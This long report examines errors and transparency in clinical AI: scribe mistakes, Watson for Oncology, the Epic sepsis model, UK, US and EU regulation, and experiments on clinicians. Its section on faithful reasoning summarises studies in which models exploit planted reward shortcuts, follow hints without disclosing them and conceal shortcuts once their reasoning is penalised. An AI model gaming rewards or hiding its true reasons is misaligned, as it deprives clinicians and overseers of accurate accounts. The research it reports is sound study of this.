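One scribe wrote olmesartan instead of irbesartan. Both drugs lower blood pressure and work in the same way, so the note would still make sense to a reader. However, a common dose of irbesartan is 150 mg a day, while the maximum for olmesartan is 40 mg. A pharmacist would probably notice olmesartan 150 mg, but wouldn't have that clue if the note left out the dose.

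The incident reports and patient complaints are short anecdotes that nobody has checked against recordings. They are still useful because they describe confused drug names and invented examinations, which Fox and colleagues and the Ontario auditors also found in simulated consultations. This overlap suggests that the errors in the simulations were not just products of artificial test cases.

### Watson for Oncology

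Almost all the cases above involve false or missing facts rather than dropped guideline conditions, probably because patients can recognise factual errors more easily. The woman with cystitis would know if a letter wrongly described her as diabetic. But she would have no reason to suspect a mistake if a system recommended nitrofurantoin despite her eGFR of 38, and if the drug failed she might blame the infection.

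Leaked documents, rather than complaints, revealed the best-known public case of advice that departed from guidance. IBM's Watson for Oncology, developed with Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York, ranked treatments for cancer patients and predates today's LLMs. In an investigation for the health news site STAT, *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments* (2018), Ross and Swetlitz described internal IBM presentations from 2017 that criticised the system's advice.

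In one example, Watson recommended chemotherapy with bevacizumab for a 65-year-old man with lung cancer and severe bleeding. Bevacizumab can cause serious bleeding, and its label warned against giving the drug to patients who already had serious bleeding. The hospital said it believed the recommendation came from a test of the system, not a real patient's care. The documents therefore show that Watson gave unsafe advice, but not that the advice harmed anyone.

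According to the presentations, IBM had trained Watson on a small number of hypothetical patients. For each type of cancer, a few specialists at the hospital decided on the right treatment, and Watson learned from their choices instead of from guidelines.

A guideline often permits several treatments and gives the conditions for each, while a specialist's choice shows only what they preferred for that patient. Suppose specialists at one hospital always chose fosfomycin for patients like the woman with cystitis. A system trained on their choices would recommend fosfomycin everywhere, although NICE also lists pivmecillinam. The advice would comply with the guideline but present a local habit as the best option. If the habit conflicted with the guideline, the system would still reproduce it, and a doctor at another hospital would not see the conflict or the specialists' reasons.

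Rare conditions are another problem. A system that learns only from example patients can't reliably learn a kidney function threshold of 45 unless the examples include patients on both sides of it. A shortage of examples with severe bleeding could explain the bevacizumab recommendation, although this is a guess. Today's LLMs are trained on far more text, including guidelines, so they are less likely to lack the rule altogether, but they can still fail to apply it.

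### Why most errors never become incident reports

A busy clinician has little reason to stop at an error in fluent text. "Demyelination" is a normal word in a neurology letter, and "continue Prozac" is a normal instruction. The patient may be the first reader who knows the sentence is false, but only if they get a copy and understand it. Healthwatch England heard from several patients who had found errors that a professional had missed.

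Many patients also don't know that software wrote the text. Of the 2,795 people in the Healthwatch poll who had had an appointment in the previous year, nearly 90% were not aware of a scribe being used, though many of those appointments probably didn't involve one. A patient who doesn't know about the scribe will report an error, if at all, as the doctor's mistake.

People whose speech an AI scribe handles badly may also find it harder to complain, and a complaints system that relies on the same kind of software would miss them. One person with a communication disability told Healthwatch that the AI-generated notes did not match their memory of the appointment or what they had meant to say. In Healthwatch England's *AI in NHS care* (2026), another person said they could not order a prescription because an AI system couldn't cope with their learning difficulties and speech.

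When someone does report an error, the explanation may leave out the AI. The London practice blamed human error, the clinic in the Healthwatch survey blamed a typo, and Green's urologist blamed dictation or transcription. If staff used those words in an incident report, a database search for AI incidents would probably miss it.

Reporting rules also exclude many cases. According to NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, the maker of a medical device has a legal duty to tell the regulator about serious incidents, meaning those that led, or might have led, to death, a serious deterioration in health or a serious threat to public health. The guidance encourages hospitals and practices to report concerns about devices through the regulator's Yellow Card scheme, and to log safety concerns in local systems that feed a national database. The maker's duty does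 not cover a scribe that is not a medical device. Even if the scribe were a medical device, an unnecessary invitation to an eye screening might not count as a serious incident.

Reporting in the United States has a similar gap. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions involving medical devices to the Food and Drug Administration, which publishes the reports in a database called MAUDE. Federal law excludes some administrative and record-keeping software from the definition of a device, so manufacturers don't have to report its errors. A report in MAUDE doesn't prove that the device caused the harm, and the agency warns against using the number of reports to estimate how often problems occur.

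For the same reason, public cases can't be used to estimate a rate. The Canadian scribe programme included 11.5 million encounters. If one note in 1,000 contained an error serious enough to complain about, there would be about 11,500 such notes. At one in 100,000, there would be 115. A few newspaper stories would be compatible with either rate.

Trends in complaints are just as hard to interpret. Gefen cites surveys by the Royal Australian College of General Practitioners in which regular use of AI scribes rose from 22% of respondents in August 2024 to 40% in November 2025. With the same error rate per note and the same number of notes per user, that growth would raise the number of errors by about 80%.

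Complaints also don't show whether scribes are worse than what they replace. One doctor quoted by Avant said their dictated reports used to contain mishearings too, and one patient told Healthwatch that a clinic letter was more accurate than some earlier ones. Healthwatch England says it is unclear whether scribes cause more or fewer inaccuracies than clinicians writing their own notes.

### When a scribe is a medical device in Britain

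On 29 July 2026, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates drugs and medical devices in the UK, published guidance on scribes, *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026). Under the guidance, whether a product is a medical device depends on its intended purpose, which is determined by what the maker claims in the instructions, labelling and advertising. A product intended for diagnosis, treatment or another medical purpose is a device, and one intended only for documentation is not. The table summarises most of the guidance's examples.

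| Product | Medical device? |
| --- | --- |
| Transcribes a consultation | No |
| Summarises a consultation for the clinician to review | No |
| Drafts a discharge summary using the patient's record | No |
| Suggests codes for conditions mentioned aloud | No |
| Summarises a consultation, and the maker claims it guides diagnosis and treatment | Yes |
| Offers "insights" that suggest diagnoses or treatments | Yes |
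| Saves notes and orders tests without a clinician's review | Yes |

The summarisers in the second and fifth rows work in exactly the same way and differ only in how they are advertised. However, a manufacturer can't avoid regulation with a disclaimer such as "not for diagnosis" if it makes medical claims elsewhere.

A scribe can also produce medical advice by mistake. Suppose a summariser adds "start nitrofurantoin" to the cystitis note, although the doctor never said it. According to the MHRA, unintended outputs do not in themselves give a product a new intended purpose, so the summariser would still not be a medical device. It would be one if its maker offered antibiotic suggestions as a feature, even if the suggestions were always right. The MHRA names hallucination as a known hazard and tells makers to reduce such risks through design before relying on warnings, but it leaves the safe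 use of products that are not devices to other guidance.

The Royal College of Physicians' *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision* objects that similar products may face different rules because of their marketing. It also argues that a summariser does more than record, since it selects which information is important enough to include. The omission cases support this argument, because a summary that leaves out last month's trimethoprim can change the next prescription without recommending anything. Brendan Delaney, a professor of medical informatics and a GP, had similarly told Nolan a year earlier that summarising gives a scribe a medical purpose and that many products ought to be in a higher risk class.

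The MHRA's approach has the advantage of not requiring device certification for every note-taking tool. NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a letter that the MHRA's chief executive also signed, describes the approach as proportionate to risk. But risk depends on the harm a wrong note can cause, which is hard to judge from the maker's stated purpose.

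It is less clear how much protection the decision removes. According to the Royal College, suppliers previously had to register a scribe as a Class I device, the lowest risk class, to join the NHS list of approved suppliers. Only devices in Class IIa or above need outside certification. Annie was a Class I device when it produced the false diabetes diagnosis, so registration does not guarantee accuracy. The bigger loss may be the duties that come with device status after a product goes on sale, including monitoring the product and reporting serious incidents.

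Few makers of healthcare scribes seem to have claimed that their products are Class I medical devices. *Trust Me, I Might be a Medical Device* reports a web search from November 2025 that found 118 products marketed as healthcare scribes. Nine claimed to be Class I devices, and the researchers could find only six of those on the MHRA's register. Not all 118 were available in Britain, and The Next Web reports that 27 scribes are in use in the NHS in England, so the search is better evidence about the market than about what doctors use.

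### NHS guidance and the safety investigation

Scribes that are not medical devices must still meet some requirements in the NHS. NHS England tells organisations to appoint a clinical safety officer, keep a log of hazards and audit the notes. Suppliers must meet a separate safety standard whether or not their product is a device. The Next Web's statement that these tools have no England-wide oversight is therefore too strong. But suppliers certify themselves for the national registry, and NHS England makes only preliminary checks that their submissions are complete.

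The main safeguard is review by the clinician. NHS England's July letter makes users responsible for reviewing and approving a scribe's output before relying on it for patient care. It also asks hospital boards to ensure that staff know how to report incidents and that contracts allow checks on a product's performance when its AI model changes. The Royal College objects that responsibility for errors will now fall more heavily on clinicians and hospitals. The London case also shows that a reviewer can find an error and still save it.

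On 6 August 2026, England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) announced an investigation of AI scribes. HSSIB's *The use of Ambient Voice Technology in hospitals* explains that use of the technology is growing faster than knowledge of its safety, and that ways of recognising and reporting AI incidents are not yet mature. In May, HSSIB had found a similar problem with electronic prescribing, where formal reporting did not reliably capture safety lessons, according to Bird & Bird's *AI Scribes in the NHS*.

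HSSIB will examine how scribes have contributed or may contribute to harm, and who is accountable for their safety. It has invited patients, families and staff to describe their experiences, which may uncover cases that were never reported as incidents. In *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations* (September 2026), HSSIB's interim chief executive also called for easy ways for patients and professionals to raise concerns about AI.

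The investigation focuses on acute hospital care for adults, so it may not cover errors in general practice, where the false diabetes diagnosis occurred. HSSIB expects to report in summer 2027. Meanwhile, NHS England is setting up national support for hospitals to adopt scribes, starting with outpatient clinics.

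## Why clinicians need to see the basis of an output

Almost every safeguard described so far ends with a clinician who reviews the output before anyone acts on it. The argument for transparency is that this review achieves little if the output is all the clinician can see. It has three steps:

1. The clinician answers for the decision.
2. Nobody can tell a fluent error from correct text just by reading it.
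3. So the clinician needs something to check the text against, and must be able to reach it in the time available.

### The argument step by step

Current rules mostly support the premise that clinicians are responsible for how they use an output. NHS England's July letter makes users responsible for reviewing and approving what an AI scribe writes, and a prescriber who gives nitrofurantoin to the woman with cystitis can't defend the choice by saying the software recommended it. Lawmakers could change this, for instance by making the manufacturer liable for wrong advice. The manufacturer would then also need the basis of the output to find out what went wrong, and the prescriber would still be the last person able to stop the wrong drug.

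Clinicians can catch implausible errors by reading the output alone, but not plausible ones, such as an eGFR of 83 in place of 38, and LLMs produce a lot of these. A tired doctor's slip is often recognisable from a misspelt drug name or an unfinished sentence, while a model's error is usually written as tidily as the text around it.

Clinicians can already open the record and the guideline on the computer, but checking a summary of several years of notes without links means doing the reading that the summary was supposed to save. Even with links, checking a 30-sentence note at ten seconds per sentence would take five minutes, which few doctors have. This is a reason to make the basis quick to check, and to check drugs, doses, allergies and test results first.

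Selective guideline adherence makes it more important for clinicians to see the basis of an output. If the output for the woman with cystitis recommends nitrofurantoin but leaves out the kidney function threshold, a prescriber who remembers the threshold will catch the error, but those who most need the advice are less likely to notice.

The dropped condition becomes visible only if the output names the recommendation and lists its conditions next to the patient's own values:

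| NICE's condition for nitrofurantoin | This patient |
| --- | --- |
| Woman aged 16 or over, not pregnant | Met (aged 71) |
| eGFR of 45 ml/minute or more | Not met (38, last week) |
| Exception at 30 to 44: suspected or proven multidrug-resistant bacteria, and benefit outweighs risk | No evidence of resistant bacteria in the record |

If a table lists the guideline's conditions in the left column and the patient's data beside them, a prescriber can see in a few seconds that a drug doesn't fit. The table also exposes missing data, because the kidney function row would show "no eGFR found". A model that fills in the left column from memory could omit a condition, so ordinary software should copy that column from the guideline, as in the line-selection method of Ive and colleagues. Model memory is unreliable even for the guideline's name, which the models in CPGBench gave correctly for at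 most 30% of recommendations.

### Four things called transparency

People use "transparency" to mean at least four things, and a product can offer one without the others. Provenance is the link from a statement to the passage it is based on. Stated reasoning is the system's account of how it reached the answer. Stated confidence is a number or phrase indicating how likely the answer is to be right. Disclosure covers how the developer built and tested the system, and it is the same for every patient.

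| | Example in the cystitis case | Failure it can expose | Failure it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Provenance | "eGFR 83" links to a laboratory report that gives 38 | Fabrication and inaccuracy | A fact or condition the output never mentions |
| Stated reasoning | "Her kidney function is normal, so I chose nitrofurantoin" | A false premise or a skipped step | An influence the model doesn't report |
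| Stated confidence | "60% sure of this dose" | A guess | An error the model is sure of, such as a superseded threshold |
| Disclosure | "Tested on women aged 18 to 50" | Use on patients unlike those in the tests | An error about this particular patient |

Provenance is the most useful of these for catching hallucinations, provided the linked source supports the output. *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested this by using software to split medical answers into single statements and compare each with the source the model had cited for it. Even when GPT-4o could search the web, about 30% of its statements had no support in the cited source, and nearly half of its answers were not fully supported. The software agreed with doctors 88% of the time, so the exact figures are uncertain, and GPT-4o is now an old model.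 But the results show that readers need to see the specific sentence that supports a statement, as well as a citation to a real page.

Linking an output to its source also does not reveal errors in the source. If a summary lists type 2 diabetes for the London patient with the false diagnosis, the link will lead to an entry that appears to confirm it.

In *Deep learning and generative AI for medical imaging and clinical decision support*, Babu, Nehemiah and colleagues (2026) rate the explainability of general LLMs as "very low" and that of systems with retrieval as "moderate", because retrieval lets a system attribute its statements to sources. These ratings are the reviewers' judgements, not measurements. They also conflate two of the items in the table, since a retrieved source lets a reader check the answer but doesn't explain how the model arrived at it.

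A model's stated confidence would be useful if it rose and fell with accuracy. In *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* (2025), the Mount Sinai group asked twelve models 1,965 multiple-choice questions from five medical specialties and had them state their confidence in their answers. The weaker models tended to be more confident. Qwen2-7B was right 46% of the time with an average confidence of 76%, while GPT-4o was right 74% of the time with an average confidence of 63%. The comparison within one model matters more to a clinician, and GPT-4o's confidence was only 5.4 percentage points higher on its right answers than on its wrong ones, the largest gap among the twelve models. A prescriber could hardly use that gap to decide which answers to check.

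### The Epic sepsis model

The best-known example of a clinical model with undisclosed workings is older than clinical LLMs. Epic, the largest American supplier of electronic health records, sold hospitals a proprietary model that scored inpatients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals used it, though little independent evidence about its performance was public.

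Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis prediction model in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. They calculated its scores for 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of which (7%) involved sepsis. They found an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.63, which is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a random patient with sepsis than to a random patient without it. Random guessing would give 0.5, and Epic's own documents reported 0.76 to 0.83.

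At the alert threshold the hospital used, the model would have flagged 18% of all stays and still missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. The model also flagged few patients whom the doctors had overlooked. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, it picked out 183 who had not received antibiotics promptly. Epic objected that hospitals have to tune the model before using it, and the study had not done this. Tuning the threshold trades missed cases against false alarms, but it doesn't change the AUC.

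*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024) suggests one reason for the poor result. Kamran and colleagues at the same university followed the model's predictions through about 77,000 hospital stays. The AUC was 0.87 when they counted predictions from the whole stay, but 0.62 when they used only those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. It fell to 0.53 for predictions made before a doctor had ordered a blood culture, a test for infection in the blood. The model was apparently picking up signs that doctors already suspected sepsis. Casey Ross reported in STAT in 2022 that Epic had overhauled the model to rely less on doctors' antibiotic orders and had begun advising hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it.

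Of the four kinds of transparency, disclosure was the one missing here. An explanation beside each alert might have shown "antibiotics ordered", which looks like a sensible reason for one patient. To see the problem, someone has to know the full list of inputs and ask what they add to what the doctor already knows. But disclosure alone would not have been enough. A label with Epic's own figure of 0.76 to 0.83 would have been reassuring, and it took a test at another hospital to show that the figure didn't hold there.

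### Whether stated reasoning is faithful

Many LLMs now write out their reasoning before they answer. A prescriber who reads "her eGFR is 38, which is below 45, so I am avoiding nitrofurantoin" can check that argument. The argument is faithful if kidney function actually led the model to avoid the drug. An unfaithful argument can still be medically sound, but the prescriber can't use it to predict what the model will do with the next patient.

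Researchers can't see the true cause of an answer directly, so they create one. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic did this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*:

1. They asked a model a multiple-choice question.
2. They asked it again with a hint that pointed to one of the options, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A.
3. If the model switched to the hinted option, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint.

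Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Both mentioned it less often on the harder of two sets of questions. Claude's unfaithful explanations were longer on average than its faithful ones, at about 2,060 tokens compared with 1,440. The researchers also trained a model on six tasks, each with a planted shortcut to a high score. It learned to use the shortcut on more than 99% of prompts, but in five of the tasks it mentioned the shortcut less than 2% of the time.

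The design is convincing because, after the researchers corrected for random variation, the switch shows that the hint mattered. It provides less evidence about hard problems, because a model can follow a hint without writing anything down, so its written reasoning may have little to do with its answer. In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), Emmons, Jenner and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that the written steps reveal much more when a task is too difficult for the model to do without them. If that carries over to medicine, a model's reasoning should be more informative about a dose it has to calculate from weight and kidney function than about a first-choice drug it recalls. Most guideline advice is closer to recalling a drug than to calculating a dose.

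Researchers have found the same weakness in medical experiments. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) had an LLM rewrite exam questions about patients to change one fact at a time, such as a symptom or a test result. They estimated how much each fact affected a model's answer and compared that with the facts cited in its explanations. Some explanations misrepresented which evidence had influenced the answer. This method is closer to clinical use than a planted hint because the hidden influence is an ordinary detail of the case. However, the experiment used too few questions to give a good estimate of how often this happens.

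*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) reports three tests of commercial models such as ChatGPT and Gemini. Altering steps in a model's written reasoning often left its answer unchanged, which suggests that those steps were not producing the answer. The models also followed planted hints without acknowledging them, but changing the position of the correct option had little effect.

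*MedOmni-45°* (2025) is larger, with 1,804 medical questions, seven kinds of misleading hint and seven models. No model combined high accuracy, high resistance to the hints and sound reasoning. The paper's definition of faithfulness is looser because it includes whether the reasoning agrees with the answer and with medical facts, so a correct argument that the model made up after reaching its answer could pass.

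Asking for reasoning can also make the answers worse. *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (2025) compared 95 models on 87 tasks that used real clinical text, and 86% of the models did consistently worse when told to reason step by step. A hospital that requires written reasoning for transparency may therefore get less accurate answers, at least with models of that generation on tasks such as extracting facts from notes.

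Training can make a model's account of what it does less accurate. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The share of shortcuts the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. According to Google safety documentation quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions increased by 26% during the run, while words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent. In a similar run without the penalty on reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start.

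That comparison makes it likely that the penalty caused the silence. The run was small, unrelated to medicine, and not part of any released model. But a developer of clinical software could easily make the same mistake by adding such a penalty deliberately. Suppose a model writes, "The doctor seems to want trimethoprim, so I'll recommend it." A developer who penalises that sentence may get a model that still defers to the doctor but gives low local resistance as its reason.

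A hospital can check the system's stated reasoning by running a version of these experiments itself. It can give the system the same case with an eGFR of 38 and then of 62. If the advice doesn't change, kidney function didn't determine it, even if the explanation cites it. The hospital can also delete the doctor's remark about preferring trimethoprim and see whether the recommendation changes. Prescribers don't have time for this during a consultation, so it is a job for the people who choose and monitor the software.

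### Validated performance instead of explanation

Some critics think the demand for explanation is a mistake. The philosopher Alex John London argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that medicine has never insisted on it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and how lithium stabilises mood is still uncertain. Evidence that these drugs worked justified their use. London thinks the same standard should apply to software, and that insisting on explanations could lead hospitals to choose a less accurate system.

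Plausible explanations have also misled doctors. In the 1980s, many gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, because irregular beats in these patients predict sudden death. The reasoning was clear and anyone could inspect it, but a large randomised trial then found that two of the drugs increased deaths.

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue that heat maps, a common way to explain image models, reassure doctors without helping them tell a good decision from a bad one. A heat map colours the parts of an X-ray that most affected the result. It may highlight one area of a lung, but it doesn't show whether the model used a sign of pneumonia there or something irrelevant, such as the edge of the heart. Doctors tend to assume that the model saw what they would have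 looked for. The researchers accept that such methods help developers find faults in a model, but for decisions about individual patients they would rely on thorough testing in many settings.

The experiments on stated reasoning support this view. An LLM's explanation has the same defect as a heat map but is more persuasive because it is written in sentences. Experiments with clinicians have also found that explanations often fail to help them reject wrong advice.

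This criticism mostly doesn't apply to provenance, though. A heat map or a written argument may misrepresent what happened inside the model. When NICE's threshold is printed next to the patient's eGFR, a prescriber can check both, and their accuracy doesn't depend on how the model produced its advice. So critics of explanation could consistently support showing clinicians the guideline and the record.

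Average performance can also hide a system's failure to apply a guideline's exceptions. Suppose a system recommends nitrofurantoin to every woman with cystitis, and the drug is suitable for all but the 5% whose eGFR is below 45. The system would be right for 95% of patients but wrong for every patient with poor kidney function. Testers can find this error by reporting results separately for those patients, as long as they think of kidney function in advance. But guidelines contain thousands of recommendations, many with several conditions, so no test will cover every combination. If the system shows the relevant conditions beside its advice, the clinician can check them against the patient being treated.

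Sometimes people can tell that a model's good test result is misleading only by looking at how the model works. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes models from the 1990s that predicted which patients with pneumonia would die. One model that people could read and understand had learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals had sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where they did well. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have taken that care away from them. A neural network was the most accurate model in the tests, but the researchers didn't use it because they had to assume it had learned the same pattern and perhaps others they couldn't see.

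London's drug analogy is weaker for LLMs than for a fixed risk score. Aspirin is the same substance every year, so evidence about it remains useful. A manufacturer can replace the model inside a product without changing the product's name, and the model can answer questions it was never tested on. The analogy also depends on the evidence being public. Regulators see the trials before a drug goes on sale, whereas hospitals using Epic's model had to rely mostly on Epic's own claims. Relying on validated performance therefore requires disclosure but not explanations.

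### The independent-review test in US law

American law treats a clinician's ability to check the software as an alternative to having a regulator check it. Since the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, decision-support software for health professionals has not counted as a medical device if it meets four criteria, which FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) interprets. In summary, the software must:

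1. not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing;
2. display or analyse medical information, such as test results and guidelines;
3. support or provide recommendations to a health professional;
4. let the professional independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

Software that fails any of these criteria is a device. The law doesn't ban such software, even when nobody can review its basis, but the usual device rules apply. The agency chooses not to enforce those rules for some products.

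The agency revised its guidance on 6 January 2026 and replaced that version on 29 January. Under the revised policy, it doesn't intend to enforce device rules when software gives only one recommendation, provided only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise meets the criteria. One of its examples, close to the cystitis case, is a tool that recommends a specific antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. Those inputs would cover the woman's trimethoprim but not her kidney function. The tool could also use her eGFR without failing the criterion on signals, because the agency counts a single laboratory result as medical information.

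For the independent-review test, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling state the intended use, the intended patients, the required inputs and, in plain language, how the developer built and validated the algorithm, according to the law firm Frier Levitt. Katten's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh* adds that the software should show relevant facts about the patient and what is known and unknown. In the cystitis case, "no eGFR found" would be one of the unknowns. These recommendations are not binding, and they would still allow an output that links to a guideline without listing the conditions of the recommendation it used.

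The FDA also thinks that a professional may be unable to review the basis of advice meant for time-critical decisions. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the agency still hasn't defined "time-critical". A sepsis alert presumably qualifies, while advice on an uncomplicated bladder infection presumably doesn't. But a clinician in a ten-minute appointment also doesn't have time to read a basis that takes five minutes, and the guidance deals more with how urgent the patient's condition is than with how little time the clinician has.

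The guidance offers little help with LLMs. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) notes that the version of 6 January doesn't mention artificial intelligence by name, although the agency's commissioner presented it as promoting AI innovation. The agency also issued it without asking for public comment. A developer can describe in plain language how it trained an LLM, but a prescriber can't learn from that description why the model chose nitrofurantoin. For LLM products, showing provenance is probably the most practical way to pass the test.

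### US certification rules

A separate set of rules requires disclosure, but most of those requirements are about to end. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies electronic health record software. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals rely on it to take part in some Medicare programmes. Since January 2025, certified software that offers a predictive tool has had to give its users 31 "source attributes", often called a model card. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), these cover who built and paid for the tool, its intended use, known risks, training data and performance, and how the developer will monitor it. This information would have been useful to a hospital considering Epic's sepsis model in 2018.

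In December 2025, ONC proposed to drop the model card, citing a lack of demonstrated clinical utility, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*. The California Attorney General (2026) responded in a letter comparing the card to a nutrition label. ONC finalised the rule, known as HTI-5, on 26 October 2026. The final rule removes 14 of the 60 certification criteria, rather than the 34 proposed, but still drops the model card. Developers also no longer have to manage the risks of these tools as a condition of certification (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*). The rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, except for a few provisions that start on 1 January 2027, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services* (2026).

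ONC's reasons for the removal were that clinicians rarely opened the cards during care, that compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms falls under the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. The first reason is easy to believe, because a doctor treating cystitis won't stop to read about training data. Nor could the card have shown that the system had misread this patient's eGFR. But most public comments opposed the removal, and some argued that the cards' main readers are the hospital staff who buy software and oversee its safety. The cards could be useful to those staff even if clinicians rarely open them.

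The argument about the FDA doesn't cover decision-support software that passes the independent-review test, because such software is not a device and the FDA doesn't review it. Nonalgorithmic concludes that only the nondiscrimination rule still applies to this software at the federal level. A hospital can still demand the 31 attributes in its contract, and demand them again whenever the supplier updates the model. Large hospital groups can insist on this more easily than small practices.

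Nonalgorithmic gives an insurance example of what outsiders learn when someone keeps records. Medicare is testing AI-assisted approval of treatments in six states, and the suppliers earn part of their fee from the money that denials save. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and human review raised this to 84%. Reviewers therefore reversed about 58% of the cases that the AI had not approved (22 of every 38). The public knows this because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for the records. The figures concern payment, not clinical advice, but a hospital would also want to know who pays for a decision support tool and how often people overrule it.

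### The EU AI Act

The European Union is moving slowly towards more disclosure. The AI Act, in force since August 2024, places its main duties on "high-risk" systems, which include AI-based medical devices that need outside certification. Under EU device rules, software that informs decisions on diagnosis or treatment generally falls into Class IIa or higher and so needs this certification. A system that advises on antibiotics would normally be high-risk, while a scribe intended only for documentation would not.

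Article 13 requires developers to make a high-risk system transparent enough that the organisations using it can interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must give its purpose, its accuracy, the known circumstances in which it may cause harm and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups of patients. They must also describe any features that help explain an output. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system, disregard its output and stay aware of automation bias. This goes further than the American model card, because it covers the use of individual outputs as well as the product in general. It still doesn't require a treatment recommendation to come with its source and conditions.

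These duties don't yet apply. They were due to apply to medical devices from 2 August 2027, but in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus, that move the date to 2 August 2028. Systems for triaging emergency patients are on a separate list of high-risk uses, for which the amendments set a date of 2 December 2027. For uses on that list, the Act also gives people a right to an explanation of the system's role in certain decisions that significantly affect them.

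A duty in Article 50 of the EU AI Act applies earlier, from 2 August 2026. Developers must ensure that people who interact directly with an AI system know they are doing so, unless it is obvious. This covers, for example, a chatbot that questions patients before an appointment, but it doesn't require the chatbot to show what its answers are based on.

The Act's duties for medical devices may be reduced before they take effect. In December 2025, after manufacturers had complained of having to satisfy two overlapping sets of rules, the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to a different part of the Act, where most of the high-risk requirements would no longer apply to them directly. The Commission could then add AI requirements through the device rules, and how much prescribers in Europe see of the basis of an output would depend on those requirements.

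## Experiments on clinicians who use AI output

American and European transparency rules are based on the idea that clinicians who can see the basis of an output will reject it when it is wrong. Researchers test this by giving clinicians output with known errors and counting how many of those errors carry over into their decisions.

### Heat maps from a biased model

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read short cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. They saw two cases without AI and six with a model's predictions. In three of those six, the researchers had deliberately biased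 the model. One biased model rated pneumonia as likely in patients aged 80 or over.

Half the clinicians also saw a heat map with each prediction. The biased model's heat map should have alerted them to the bias because, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, it highlighted signs of age such as low bone density, which have nothing to do with pneumonia.

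Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how far their accuracy moved from that baseline, in percentage points.

| | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heat maps recovered only 2.3 points of the lost accuracy, and that difference could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). Even a recovery of 7.2 points would leave clinicians less accurate than they were without AI.

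The experiment measures what happens when a model fails, not the overall effect of using AI, because a model that is biased in half of its cases is much worse than one a hospital would knowingly buy. On these figures, predictions without heat maps would still raise average accuracy if the biased model produced fewer than about one in five of them (2.9 ÷ 14.2 ≈ 20%).

Heat maps add little to clinicians' accuracy even when nobody has tampered with the model. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the AI's prediction. It was 88.5% when they also saw a heat map, but this further gain was not significant.

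### Wrong diagnoses from an LLM

Training clinicians to expect errors might work better than showing them explanations. In the trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested 44 physicians in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. The physicians had 75 minutes for six written cases and could choose to consult GPT-4o's advice. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put deliberate errors into the advice on three cases.

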